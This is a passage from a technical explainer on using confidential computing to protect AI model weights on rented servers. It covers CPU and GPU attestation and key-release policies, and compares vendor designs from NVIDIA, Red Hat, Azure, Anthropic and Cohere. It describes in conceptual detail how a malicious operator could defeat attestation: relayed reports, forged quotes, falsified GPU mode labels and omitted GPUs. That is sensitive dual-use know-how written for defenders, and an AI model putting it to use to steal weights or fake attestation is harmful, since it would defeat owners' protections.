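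Chuang and colleagues suggest listing CPUs as well, and accepting only those known to be in secure places. That would stop the use of the stolen key in TEE.fail, because the certificates behind a forged quote still lead back to the machine the key came from. It wouldn't stop DDRop or Mior on a listed server, because the server's own hardware signs the false measurement.

Identifying the machine also helps with a weakness in the owner's connection to the guest. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for ordinary web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to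 a malicious one. The problem affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. These attacks don't involve GPUs, but they too work because the evidence identifies the software and not the server.

### Signed records of what is in a server

A list of good CPUs and a list of good GPUs don't show that a particular CPU and GPU belong together. Someone could sign a record of the pairing, called a platform-composition endorsement. The server's manufacturer would be a better signer than the operator.

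Intel has a related scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has a permanent registration ID and a second ID that can be reset, and a company signs a statement that it owns the platform with those IDs. The owner of a model can then check whose CPU produced a quote. As *Proof of Cloud* describes it, the scheme identifies the platform's owner but not the GPUs installed in the platform.

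A record that also listed the GPUs would stop most borrowed reports, even if the quote were forged, because the quote would trace to one server's CPU and the report to another server's GPU. To get around this, an attacker would need to defeat the CPU in a server that has its own listed confidential GPU. An operator with a rack of such servers could do that, then run the stolen model in an unprotected virtual machine and use the server's genuine GPU only to sign reports.

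The record also goes out of date when a technician replaces a failed card. If the operator moves a listed card to another building and forwards the guest's traffic to it, the record still matches.

### Proving where the server is

*Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, proposes a way to prove that a confidential VM is running in a particular provider's data centre. It adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that records what the host loads at start-up and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies each of its TPMs, which in effect certifies that the server is in its data centre.

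Requesting a CPU quote and a TPM quote with the same nonce doesn't prove that both come from the same server. In what the paper calls a mix-and-match attack, the operator runs the guest on a server it can physically tamper with and forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. The attack works like the GPU relay, with a TPM in place of the GPU. Both signatures are genuine and the nonces match. If the two servers run the same software, their measurements can match too.

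The paper's defence for bare-metal servers, where the customer rents the whole machine, has five steps:

1. While the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that provides the guest's virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores the results.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those stored values match an approved host.
3. The physical TPM signs a digest of the new public key, which connects it to the provider's certificate.
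4. The guest puts a hash of the same public key in its CPU quote.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and nonces, compares the hash, and confirms that the virtual TPM and the CPU recorded the same guest software.

If an operator substitutes another server's TPM quote after the guest has made its CPU quote, the hash comparison fails. If the operator modifies the host software to help with the substitution, the virtual TPM's key stops working. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers and proved, in a formal model, that the system ties the guest to its location even when the host software is hostile.

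The proof assumes that the provider certifies its TPMs honestly and doesn't tamper with its own servers. The authors consider this economically rational, because a provider would lose more in reputation from a physical attack than it could gain. The assumption fits the running example fairly well, since the model owner distrusts the operator's software but relies on the operator not to open the server. The proof gives no assurance if the operator is willing to carry out a physical attack.

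Rezabek and colleagues stress that matching measurements don't identify a machine. The TPM's certificate and the CPU's hardware ID do that. To reject quotes forged with a key stolen elsewhere, a verifier should therefore also check that the CPU's ID belongs to the provider and, ideally, that the CPU and TPM are in the same server.

The design covers the CPU and the TPM, not the GPU. It might still help against forwarded traffic, because software that relayed GPU commands over a network would have to run on the host, and the bare-metal version measures the hypervisor. The owner would need to approve a specific hypervisor and know that it connects guests only to physical cards in the same server. The paper's simpler version for ordinary rented virtual machines, where the provider runs the virtual TPM and the customer relies on its integrity, doesn't provide this assurance. The design also doesn't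 yet work on AMD processors, which lack runtime measurement registers like those in TDX.

Some clouds already offer partial evidence of where a machine is. Rezabek (2026) notes that Google signs the certificates for its virtual TPMs and that Microsoft's attestation service issues tokens for TEEs on Azure. Both suit customers who have a contract with the provider, but each works only for its own provider.

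*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* instead uses small timing differences in a GPU's memory to recognise the individual chip, and adds evidence of its network location. The method needs no special hardware or vendor keys. But it is meant for ordinary tenants with consumer cards, and the host in the running example controls much of what the guest can observe. Rezabek and colleagues also warn that location estimates based on network delay are inaccurate.

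### Device assignment and physical security

TDISP and PCIe link encryption should stop a host from forwarding traffic in software, because the hypervisor doesn't have the link's keys. An attacker would need hardware that carried the PCIe traffic itself to a distant card. As explained earlier, the guest would also detect a GPU swapped in after attestation.

TDISP does not stop an attacker who forges a quote and pairs it with a report from another GPU. The unprotected virtual machine never assigns itself a GPU, and the attacker can make up the device evidence that the CPU is supposed to vouch for. Linux developers were also still working on "basic functionality" for AMD's version of TDISP in October, according to a talk description from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026).

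Guarded buildings and controlled deliveries address the physical attacks, but a remote owner can't verify them from a quote. They also don't prevent Mior, so the owner needs both a trustworthy site and current firmware.

| Defence | Substitute GPU | Forwarded traffic | Borrowed report with a forged CPU quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted GPUs | Stops it | Stops it if the distant GPU isn't listed | Stops it if the lending GPU isn't listed |
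| List of accepted CPUs | No effect | No effect | Stops quotes signed with a key stolen from an unlisted CPU |
| Signed record of which CPU and GPUs share a server | Stops it while the record is current | Stops it unless a listed card has moved | Stops it unless the attacker controls a listed pair |
| TPM-based proof of location | No effect | Might stop it on bare metal, if the owner approves the hypervisor | Can stop quotes forged outside the provider's sites, if the verifier checks the CPU's ID |
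| TDISP with link encryption | Reveals a swap after attestation | Stops forwarding in software | No effect |
| Minimum CPU firmware version | No effect | No effect | Stops Fabricked, and Mior once the server has the fix, but not TEE.fail |
| Physical security | Makes tampering with cards harder | No effect if the distant GPU is outside the secure site | Stops TEE.fail and DDRop on servers at that site, but not Mior |

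## Could a GPU outside confidential mode, or an unlisted one, go undetected?

An operator could hide an unprotected GPU from the model owner without borrowing a report from another server. It could leave the guest's GPU outside confidential mode and have software report otherwise. On a server with several GPUs, it could leave one unprotected and send good reports from the rest. An owner who requires a signed report from the GPU will catch the false status, but checking signatures won't reveal a GPU that has sent no report.

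### The GPU's modes

NVIDIA defines three modes for the H100:

- **Off**: the GPU works like an ordinary H100, with no confidential-computing features active.
- **On**: the GPU activates all its firewalls and turns off its performance counters.
- **Development** (CC-DevTools): programs go through the same steps as in confidential mode, but the GPU drops the protections and turns the counters back on, so that developers can see what is slowing their code.

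Development mode has legitimate uses. Asad and Grunseid turned on a GPU debug mode for some of their Blackwell tests because they couldn't otherwise time individual commands. But a GPU in development mode is also harder to tell from a protected one than a GPU with everything switched off, because programs run much as they would on a protected GPU.

The operator chooses the mode by sending commands to the GPU from the host over PCIe. In setup instructions from Lenovo Press, an administrator loops through a server's GPUs and sets the mode on each one separately. The GPU stores the setting and applies it at its next reset. The model owner has no part in this and has to find out afterwards which mode the operator chose.

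### Which facts does the GPU sign?

NVIDIA's published list of GPU claims for its verifiers doesn't include the GPU's mode, so the owner has to infer it. The GPU signs measurements of settings that should differ between modes, such as the PCIe firewall and whether the GPU follows a production or development policy. The verifier compares these measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and reports the result in the `measres` claim. If `measres` is "success", the owner can conclude that the GPU was in a state NVIDIA approves for confidential work.

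The result format that Kostal and colleagues proposed in July 2026 includes a purpose claim, which comes closer to identifying the mode. The format keeps claims copied from the GPU's evidence apart from claims the verifier adds, but the purpose claim is in neither group. The draft doesn't specify which signed measurement the purpose claim comes from, so the owner has to trust NVIDIA's verifier to get it right.

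| Statement | Where it comes from | When the owner can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, nonce, driver and VBIOS versions | The GPU, under its signature | When the signature traces back to NVIDIA |
| `measres`, `secboot`, `dbgstat`, overall result | The verifier | When the owner trusts the verifier |
| Purpose, such as `CC-Bounce-Buffer` | The verifier | When the owner trusts the verifier |
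| "CC status: ON" | The driver in the guest | Only as a hint, even when the CPU quote covers the driver |
| Mode label in Kubernetes | Management software | Never, if the operator controls that software |

The `secboot` claim concerns secure boot, in which the GPU checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Citing an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, Gu and colleagues give the secure boot order on Hopper as an external security chip (if the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor, the GSP and then SEC2. A value of "true" means that the GPU started with firmware NVIDIA had signed. It doesn't show that the firmware is current or that confidential mode is on.

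The `dbgstat` claim gives the state of the GPU's debugging facilities. A value of "disabled" rules out one way into the GPU, but doesn't show that the firewall against the host is active. NVIDIA defines both claims in one line each and doesn't name the measurements behind them. An owner should require both claims as well as matching measurements.

In Kostal and colleagues' format, `secureboot` describes how the virtual machine started. The TDX section has its own debug flag, which shows whether the host can read the guest's memory. A policy that checks only these two fields doesn't check the GPU, a mistake that similar field names could cause.

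### When software reports the wrong mode

Suppose the operator leaves confidential mode off on the guest's only GPU and wants the owner to believe it is on. The easiest way is to falsify a Kubernetes label. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a label that gives the mode last applied to a server's GPUs: `on`, `off`, `ppcie` or `failed`. Management software maintains the label, so an operator who runs that software can set it to `on`.

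A status from inside the guest is somewhat better. Google Cloud's *Verify confidential computing mode on GPU* tells users to run `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f`, which prints "CC status: ON". That line comes from the driver, so an operator who has replaced the driver or the command can make it read anything. Even an unmodified driver might accept a host program that imitates a GPU, because it isn't clear how thoroughly the driver checks the GPU's certificates.

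The deception fails when the owner requires a GPU report:

- A real GPU with the mode off probably can't give the guest a report at all. The driver sets up its SPDM session when confidential mode is on, and Intel lists the mode as a requirement for collecting evidence with the C version of its client.
- If such a GPU did produce a report by another route, its measurements should differ from the reference values, and `measres` would be "fail".
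- An imitation GPU can make up a report, but the signature won't trace back to NVIDIA.

The owner's software must therefore treat a missing GPU report as a failure. If it skips the check when GPU evidence is missing, it will accept the unprotected machine.

A GPU in development mode produces a report, but NVIDIA states that the report clearly identifies such a GPU and that attestation fails. The GPU's ready state is already set in this mode, so a guest that skips attestation or ignores the result could start sending it weights immediately. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until software sets that state.

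An owner who reads only the CPU quote would accept all of these machines, because the quote has no field for the GPU's mode. In *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, an account of building such a system for the GPU network Chutes, Agar writes that some implementations produce a valid CPU quote while the GPU and its memory stay open to whoever controls the host.

### Eight GPUs and seven reports

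Suppose the model owner's virtual machine has eight GPUs. Seven are in confidential mode and the eighth is not. The collector sends seven reports, all with valid signatures, the right nonce and matching measurements. None of them has to include information about the eighth GPU. If the application then loads part of the model onto that GPU, the operator can read that part.

The overall result in Intel's token wouldn't reveal an omitted GPU, because it covers only the GPUs "in the request". Intel sets no minimum number, so seven good reports from a machine with eight GPUs would still produce the value "true".

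Collection software can also leave out a GPU unintentionally. The C version of Intel's client stops with an error if any GPU has an unsupported architecture. The documentation for the Go version mentions no such error and describes collecting a report from "each supported device", so the Go version may skip an older GPU that has no confidential mode.

Three sets make the problem precise:

- **D** is the set of GPUs that the guest can use.
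- **R** is the set of GPUs whose reports the verifier accepted.
- **W** is the set of GPUs that will receive the weights.

The owner needs every GPU in W to be in R (W ⊆ R). Valid signatures establish that each GPU in R is good, but they don't restrict which GPUs are in W.

The simplest remedy is to check the result against an expected count. An owner who rented eight GPUs can reject any result that doesn't have exactly eight entries. The operator might respond by having one good GPU sign two reports, so that seven GPUs produce eight reports.

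The owner can prevent that by requiring unique device identities, which in Intel's token means eight different `ueid` values. Labels such as `GPU-0` and `GPU-1` aren't enough, because they are keys for the entries and don't identify the hardware.

A virtual machine could still have a ninth GPU. The owner would receive eight good reports with eight different identities, but the application might use the ninth GPU. To prevent this, the owner needs **measured guest code** that lists every GPU the guest can see, requests a report from each, and stops if any report is missing or bad. This code ensures that D = R, and since the guest can send weights only to GPUs in D, W ⊆ R.

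The hypervisor controls which GPUs appear in the guest's list, but hiding one doesn't help the operator, because the guest can't send weights to a hidden GPU. An honest collector also prevents the operator from substituting a relayed report for a missing one.

The expected configuration has to come from someone the owner trusts. Chutes publishes the GPU configuration it expects for each type of server, along with the CPU measurements it accepts. Customers can check the evidence against this fixed list, but they have to trust Chutes, which wrote it. The owner in the running example can use its own record of what it rented.

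A device can also go missing without an attack. NVIDIA warned that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper systems made a GPU or switch more likely to drop off the PCIe bus during power cycling. If a GPU disappears completely, the guest can't send it weights, so the owner loses capacity but not secrets. A check that requires all eight GPUs would still stop the model from starting, so the owner may want a separate policy that allows seven.

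### Evidence about the links between GPUs

When several GPUs share a model, data also travels between them over NVLink, and NVSwitch chips route the traffic. In the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested, every GPU connects to all four switches.

Hopper's standard confidential mode gives each virtual machine one GPU. To use more, the operator has to choose Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one virtual machine. This mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so a switch with altered firmware could copy or change the data passing through it. The owner therefore also needs evidence from the switches.

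An NVIDIA tool checks whether every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode and whether the devices are connected as expected. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool counts eight GPUs and four switches, attests the GPUs and then the switches, and sets the GPUs to ready. Users can't change the policies it applies.

The tool's final table of successes is only text printed by a program in the guest. In NVIDIA's example, the program also generates its own nonces, one for the GPUs and one for the switches. A remote owner can rely on the count, the connection check and the freshness of the reports only if the CPU quote covers this program.

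The verifier's results can also include evidence about the connections, since the latest version of NVIDIA's GPU claims has an optional list identifying each GPU's physical interfaces to the switches. A verifier could check these lists against the switches that supplied reports and treat a connection to any other switch as a sign that something is missing.

A verifier also needs to determine which GPU arrangement the evidence describes. Google Cloud has separate evidence types for a single GPU, Protected PCIe and multi-GPU passthrough. The client supplies the evidence, so the verifier should confirm that the evidence matches the stated type. Otherwise a client could present eight GPUs with plaintext links as a system with encrypted links.

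### How much do plaintext links matter?

Agar considers the risk in Protected PCIe mode limited. The links run entirely on the server's baseboard, where host software can't reach them, and a firewall in each GPU stops other GPUs from reading its protected memory. An attacker would have to attach a probe to the board.

A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* agrees that a physical attack could expose the data, but adds that an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode NVLink traffic because NVLink is proprietary. That makes an attack harder, but it is weak protection to rely on. The TEE.fail team built its memory probe for far less money than an earlier estimate, although the probe reads DDR5, which is a public standard, unlike NVLink.

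Protected PCIe is therefore reasonable for an owner who trusts the operator not to open the server, as in the running example. In this mode, NVIDIA aims to stop probes from reading PCIe traffic, but not NVLink traffic.

Avoiding NVLink slows data transfers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes combining several virtual machines with one confidential H100 each. All the data then has to pass through the CPUs, which limits transfers to 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without confidential computing.

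Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but the feature arrived after the GPUs did. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590. Another post explains that dedicated hardware encrypts the links at close to their full speed.

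Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks support the claim about speed. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% when they ran a large model on eight B200s, and by about 1.5% on four. It reduced training throughput on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs.

Even with link encryption, the owner needs a count of the GPUs and a good report from each one. Link encryption protects data as it travels between GPUs, but the receiving GPU has to decrypt the data to use it.

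### What the no-sharing assumption means for a split model

Kostal and colleagues' assumption that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other, over NVLink for example, is awkward for large models.

A model that doesn't fit in one GPU's memory has to be split. One common method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer among the GPUs. If a layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, two GPUs can share the work like this:

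*Wx* = *W*₁*x*₁ + *W*₂*x*₂.

One GPU stores *W*₁ and computes *W*₁*x*₁, while the other does the same with *W*₂ and *x*₂. They then have to exchange their partial results to add them, and they repeat this throughout the model.

The guest can load each part of the weights directly onto the right GPU, so the weights needn't cross NVLink. But the partial results depend on both the weights and the user's prompt. If these results count as confidential data, as they should, the model breaks the draft's assumption. In principle, someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and partial results could solve for the weights.

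The assumption does fit data parallelism, in which each GPU has a complete copy of the model and answers separate requests. This requires a model small enough for one GPU. Agar reports that on Chutes' servers without NVLink, where GPUs exchange data through the bounce buffer, tensor parallelism was too slow to use but data parallelism worked well.

The token provides no way to check the assumption that data sent between GPUs is encrypted. The draft defines no section for switches and no claim about NVLink, and it explicitly excludes rules for how data flows within a particular workload. A token could therefore list eight GPUs with the best possible status and mark all the parts as bound together even if the GPUs were exchanging plaintext.

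An owner whose model is split across GPUs therefore needs more than this token. On Hopper, the owner also needs reports from the switches and has to decide whether to accept unencrypted links. On Blackwell, the owner needs evidence that the GPUs are in the mode that encrypts the links.

### What can change after attestation?

Kostal and colleagues also assume a fixed set of GPUs. Their draft requires that hot-plugging (adding a GPU while the machine is running) be blocked, and any update to the result requires a full new attestation. The draft doesn't specify who should block hot-plugging, but it has to be the guest, because the hypervisor, which attaches devices, belongs to the operator.

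A measured guest could refuse to load the driver for any GPU that appears after start-up. On a system with bounce buffers, the new GPU couldn't read the guest's private memory by itself, so it would be harmless as long as no program used it.

Resets are harder to prevent. Alibaba Cloud notes that the host can still reset a confidential GPU, though it can't read the GPU's data. The operator could store "off" as the new mode, reset the GPU and wait for the guest to reconnect. The reset erases the old weights, so the operator gains nothing from them.

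The GPU would come back with the same device identity, so an owner who compared only identities wouldn't notice the change. The guest should detect it, because its old encrypted session no longer works. The danger is that a recovery script reloads the driver and sends the weights again without requesting a new report.

Routine maintenance can have similar effects. Google Cloud warns that restarting one of NVIDIA's background services can break the secure connection and force the user to reboot the virtual machine. As of August 2025, users in Protected PCIe mode could get new encryption keys only by shutting down and relaunching the virtual machine. By default, NVIDIA also requires a reset when a GPU moves between NVLink partitions, which are groups of connected GPUs.

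These events should trigger a new check:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine starts or restarts | The CPU quote and the evidence from every GPU and switch |
| A GPU resets, or the driver opens a new session | A new report from that GPU, before it receives any weights |
| A GPU or switch appears or disappears | The full device list and a new report from every device |
| A GPU moves to another virtual machine or NVLink partition | The device list and all reports for each virtual machine affected |
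| Somebody updates the driver or GPU firmware | The CPU's evidence about the driver, and the GPU's versions and measurements |
| A fixed time has passed | Everything, with a new nonce and current revocation data |

If the owner relies only on a timer and checks once an hour, the operator could reset a GPU just after one check and have almost an hour before the next. Software in the guest can react to a reset immediately, but it may not learn that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate unless it checks again. The owner therefore needs both a timer and measured code that stops work when a device changes.

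Chutes requires attestation when a virtual machine boots, when its server joins the network and whenever a new workload starts. That schedule suits short jobs, but if a model runs for weeks as one workload, none of those checks would detect a GPU that reset halfway through.

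## When should a model's decryption key be released?

Attestation protects the weights only if the model owner withholds the decryption key until the checks have passed. Most designs leave this to a key broker, a service that stores the key and applies the owner's release policy to each request. The owner can't take back a key once it has been released, so the policy has to be right before the first request arrives.

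### From storage to GPU memory

Suppose the weights are a 60 GB file. The owner encrypts the file with a 32-byte model key, M, and uploads it to the operator's storage. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' servers. The handling of keys comes from *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

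1. The owner builds the guest image, records its expected measurements, and gives the broker M and a release policy.
2. The operator starts the guest and attaches the GPU. The driver and the GPU set up their encrypted session.
3. The guest asks the broker for M, and the broker replies with a new nonce.
4. The guest generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
5. The guest collects a GPU report, then a CPU quote that commits to the nonce, the GPU report and the guest's public key.
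6. The broker has a verifier check the evidence, then applies the policy to the result.
7. If the request passes, the broker encrypts M to the guest's public key, which is called wrapping, and sends it.
8. The guest unwraps M, reads the encrypted file and decrypts it in private memory.
9. The driver encrypts the weights again under the session keys. The GPU fetches and decrypts them.
10. The guest starts accepting users' requests.

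The weights end up in plaintext in the guest's private memory and in the GPU's protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that could obtain the key themselves, so the CPU would only pass on ciphertext and wouldn't need a TEE. NVIDIA's current GPUs don't work this way, so the guest has to be trustworthy too.

An owner with many models can use envelope encryption. The broker keeps one master key that never leaves it, and each model's M sits next to its weights, encrypted under the master key. The guest sends the encrypted M along with its evidence, and the broker decrypts M and wraps it for that guest.

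### Why the broker wraps the key

All of the guest's network traffic passes through the operator's host. If the broker sent M unprotected, the operator could copy it and decrypt the file on its own disk without attacking either TEE.

An ordinary TLS connection doesn't show the broker whether it is talking to the guest or to a program on the host, because TLS usually proves the server's identity to the client but not the client's to the server. The operator could open the connection itself, pass the nonce to the guest and return the guest's genuine evidence. The broker would then send M to the operator over the encrypted connection.

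It isn't enough for the guest to send a public key, K, next to its evidence either. The operator can replace K with a key of its own, K′. The broker then sends

Encrypt(K′, M),

which the operator can decrypt. If the operator encrypts M again to K and forwards it, the guest starts normally and neither side notices the theft.

This attack fails if the report data in the CPU quote includes a hash of K. The broker hashes the public key it received, and the hash of K′ doesn't match the one in the quote. The operator can still copy the broker's response, Encrypt(K, M), but can't decrypt it because the private key is in the guest's memory.

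The guest also needs to authenticate the broker. An operator who impersonates the broker doesn't learn M, but could give the guest the key to a different model, and users would then send their prompts to a model the operator had chosen. The measured image should therefore contain the certificate that the guest uses to authenticate the broker.

### A release policy

For a guest with one H100, the broker should release M only if all of these conditions hold:

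1. The CPU quote's signature traces back to Intel or AMD, debugging is off, and the CPU's firmware meets the owner's minimum version.
2. The guest's measurements match an image on the owner's current list. They cover the GPU driver, the CUDA libraries, the collector and the program that runs the model, and the image doesn't let anybody log in.
3. The evidence contains exactly one GPU report.
4. Every GPU report comes from an H100, has a valid signature and unrevoked certificates, and matches NVIDIA's reference values. Secure boot is on and debugging is disabled.
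5. The quote and every GPU report contain the nonce that the broker issued for this request, and nobody has used that nonce before.
6. The broker can recompute the quote's report data from the nonce, the GPU report, its certificates and the guest's public key.

The broker treats a missing or unknown value as a failure. If the request passes, the broker wraps M only to the public key from condition 6. An owner who rents eight GPUs would change condition 3 to require eight reports, each from a different GPU, and in Protected PCIe mode would also require evidence from the switches.

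Three requests show how the conditions work together. Request A has complete and current evidence. Request B has a valid CPU quote but no GPU evidence. Request C has a GPU report with a different nonce.

| Condition | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CPU | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Guest image | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Number of GPU reports | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4. State of every GPU | Pass | Nothing to check | Pass |
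| 5. Freshness | Pass | Pass for the CPU | Fail |
| 6. Binding | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Broker's decision | Release M | Refuse | Refuse |

Request B shows why the policy needs a count. "Every GPU report is good" is true of an empty list, and many programming languages evaluate it that way, so a policy with only conditions 1, 2 and 4 could release M to a guest whose GPU is outside confidential mode. The approved image should have stopped before sending such a request, but the owner's list might still include an old test image that runs without a GPU.

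In request C, the GPU report contains the nonce from a request made that morning. NVIDIA's signature is valid and the measurements match. The binding check also passes, because the broker received the same report that the guest hashed. But somebody could have reset the GPU into another mode since the morning.

A nonce mismatch in the GPU report might have an innocent cause, such as a collector that saves reports to speed up restarts. The broker should still refuse to release the key, issue a new nonce and let the guest try again. It also has to compare the nonce with its own record rather than rely on the verifier's report of a match. If the guest derives the GPU's nonce from its own public key, the broker compares the nonce in the report with that derived value instead.

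### Trustee

Trustee, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, covers most of this policy. It consists of a broker, a service that checks evidence and a service that stores reference values. Red Hat (2026) describes how its version handles a request from a guest with a GPU.

An agent in the guest asks for a secret, receives a challenge and replies with the CPU and GPU evidence. Trustee and NRAS check the evidence, and Trustee then issues a token with a section for each chip. A separate policy determines from the token whether to release the secret. By default, both sections must be "affirming".

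Red Hat's sample token contains grades for eight aspects of each chip's trustworthiness. Five are 0 for both chips, which means the verifier reached no conclusion. Red Hat writes that the default policy requires all eight aspects to be affirming, but the sample would fail that test, so the policy presumably depends on each chip's overall status. The identity of the individual machine or GPU is one of the ungraded aspects, so an owner who wants to accept only listed GPUs has to add a rule for that.

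The owner also has to supply the CPU's reference values, because the list starts empty. Red Hat's tool for computing them takes the guest's kernel command line as an input. In the demonstration, that command line includes a setting that lets users inspect the token, which Red Hat warns can expose the workload to attack. An owner who tried the demonstration and left its reference values in place would later release keys to guests with that setting on.

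A more serious mistake is to use Trustee's "Permissive" profile in production. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, this profile is for development and testing, and its release policy allows all requests.

Red Hat tested H100 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. This version allows only one confidential GPU per pod, so it can't serve a model that needs several. The owner, or somebody the owner trusts, has to run Trustee, because an operator who ran it could read M.

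### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In NVIDIA's architecture, the customer who licenses the model has the same role as the operator in the running example. The model provider controls the key policy and is responsible for securing the guest image, while the customer controls the infrastructure and decides how to keep the service available.

The virtual machine version uses Fortanix's software to check evidence and store keys, while the Kubernetes version uses Trustee. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for the Kubernetes version, the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values for the guest, the workload and the GPU. An untrusted operator could therefore register its own image that copies the weights, and the broker would release the model's decryption key to that image. The model owner should approve every reference value itself.

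In both versions, the evidence includes the verifier's nonce. NVIDIA doesn't specify a hash that joins the GPU report to the CPU quote, so an implementation could follow the architecture and link the two with only a shared nonce.

Fortanix says it issues a "Composite Attestation Certificate" that binds the two TEEs into one identity. In describing this step, it mentions checking both reports' signatures but no value that links the reports. It also says that NRAS verifies the driver stack and the loaded container, but the GPU report covers neither the driver's code nor the container. Before relying on the certificate, the owner should ask Fortanix what test establishes the binding.

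NVIDIA lists requests and actions that must fail in a correctly configured Kubernetes system, including requests made with an altered guest image, a GPU outside confidential mode or expired reference data, and attempts to open a command line in the guest. The list doesn't include a missing GPU report or a wrong nonce, so an owner should add requests B and C.

The architecture supports several Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA validated the Fortanix version on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two AMD EPYC 9555 processors. The EPYC 9555 belongs to the same 9005 series as the processor on which researchers ran the Mior attack, so the minimum firmware version in condition 1 matters for these servers.

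Physical attacks are a bigger concern here than in the running example, where the owner relies on a cloud company not to open its servers. A customer who has the server in its own building can work on it undisturbed, and might want to keep the model after its licence ends. NVIDIA writes in its introduction to the architecture that the model provider "retains exclusive control" of the weights, but that depends on the customer not attempting the kind of memory-bus attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

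### Cloud key services

Azure's secure key release provides the broker's function as a cloud service. As Microsoft describes it, the owner stores a key in Azure Key Vault with a release policy. The guest gets a signed token from Microsoft's attestation service and sends it to the vault. If the token's claims match the policy, the vault wraps the key with a public key from the token.

Microsoft's sample policy requires a token from a particular attestation server and checks two claims, that the guest runs under AMD SEV-SNP and that it is an "azure-compliant-cvm". Request B would therefore pass. A guest running entirely different software would also pass, because the policy doesn't check the launch measurement, even though the sample token includes it. Microsoft also limits access by letting only the Azure identity assigned to the owner's virtual machine use the key. That identity shows which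 account the machine belongs to but doesn't show what software it is running.

Azure rents out confidential GPUs. Su announced their general availability in *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines* and called Azure the first cloud to offer them. A model owner using the vault with such a machine could have the guest check its GPU first and request the key only if the check succeeds. The release policy would then have to require the measurements of an image known to do this.

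The sample also does little to ensure that tokens are fresh. A token is valid for eight hours, and the sample script requests one without a nonce. Wrapping prevents a thief from using a stolen token to get the key, but the guest could present a token issued seven hours earlier, before somebody changed its software.

The larger problem in the running example is that Microsoft operates the hypervisor, the attestation service and the vault, so an owner who distrusts Microsoft would be relying on it to guard the key. Google's Confidential Space has the same problem, although its policies can test more about the workload, such as who signed the container image (Google Cloud, *Attestation assertions*).

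### Designs from AI companies

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that holds the key.

The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the service's key-release policy and decrypt the weights without involving a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service.

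The owner can instead run the service on its own machine, which removes both risks. But the owner then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write software that validates attestation correctly, which the white paper calls a challenging engineering task.

The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this is effectively required for the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights. It is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no secure permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the memory of a machine that must stay on.

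For the running example, the owner's machine is the most practical choice for releasing keys. It leaves the final decision with the owner, who can still release keys if every rented server restarts.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the white paper, describes a design the company was working on for its own models. Most of the inference server, which changes often, has no access to the plaintext weights. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by a build system that requires several engineers to review the code. A key server releases the decryption keys after a TPM proves that the approved loader is running.

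This design mainly protects the weights from faults and intruders in the rest of Anthropic's own software. It doesn't protect against the operator in the running example. Anthropic wrote that support for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators wasn't well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The company called the design early research and did not say whether or when it would use it.

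*Security Model*, from the AI company Cohere, covers a confidential version of its hosted service, Model Vault. The document treats the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere, which operates the service, as separate parties, but it focuses mainly on customers' data rather than the model's weights.

| Design | Who controls the key | What must pass before release | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
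| Trustee, Red Hat's version | Whoever runs Trustee, ideally the model owner | CPU and GPU evidence, by default | One GPU per pod; preview only |
| NVIDIA's architecture with Fortanix | The model provider sets the policy | CPU and GPU evidence | Several Hopper and Blackwell models |
| Azure secure key release, sample policy | The owner sets the policy, but Microsoft runs the vault | Two claims about the virtual machine | The policy doesn't test the GPU |
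| Anthropic's research design | Anthropic's key server | TPM evidence about the loader | No GPU evidence in the published description |

### Early boot or after the GPU check?

If a guest's main disk is encrypted, a small program in the initial ramdisk has to obtain the disk key before the guest can finish starting. The GPU driver may also be on that disk.

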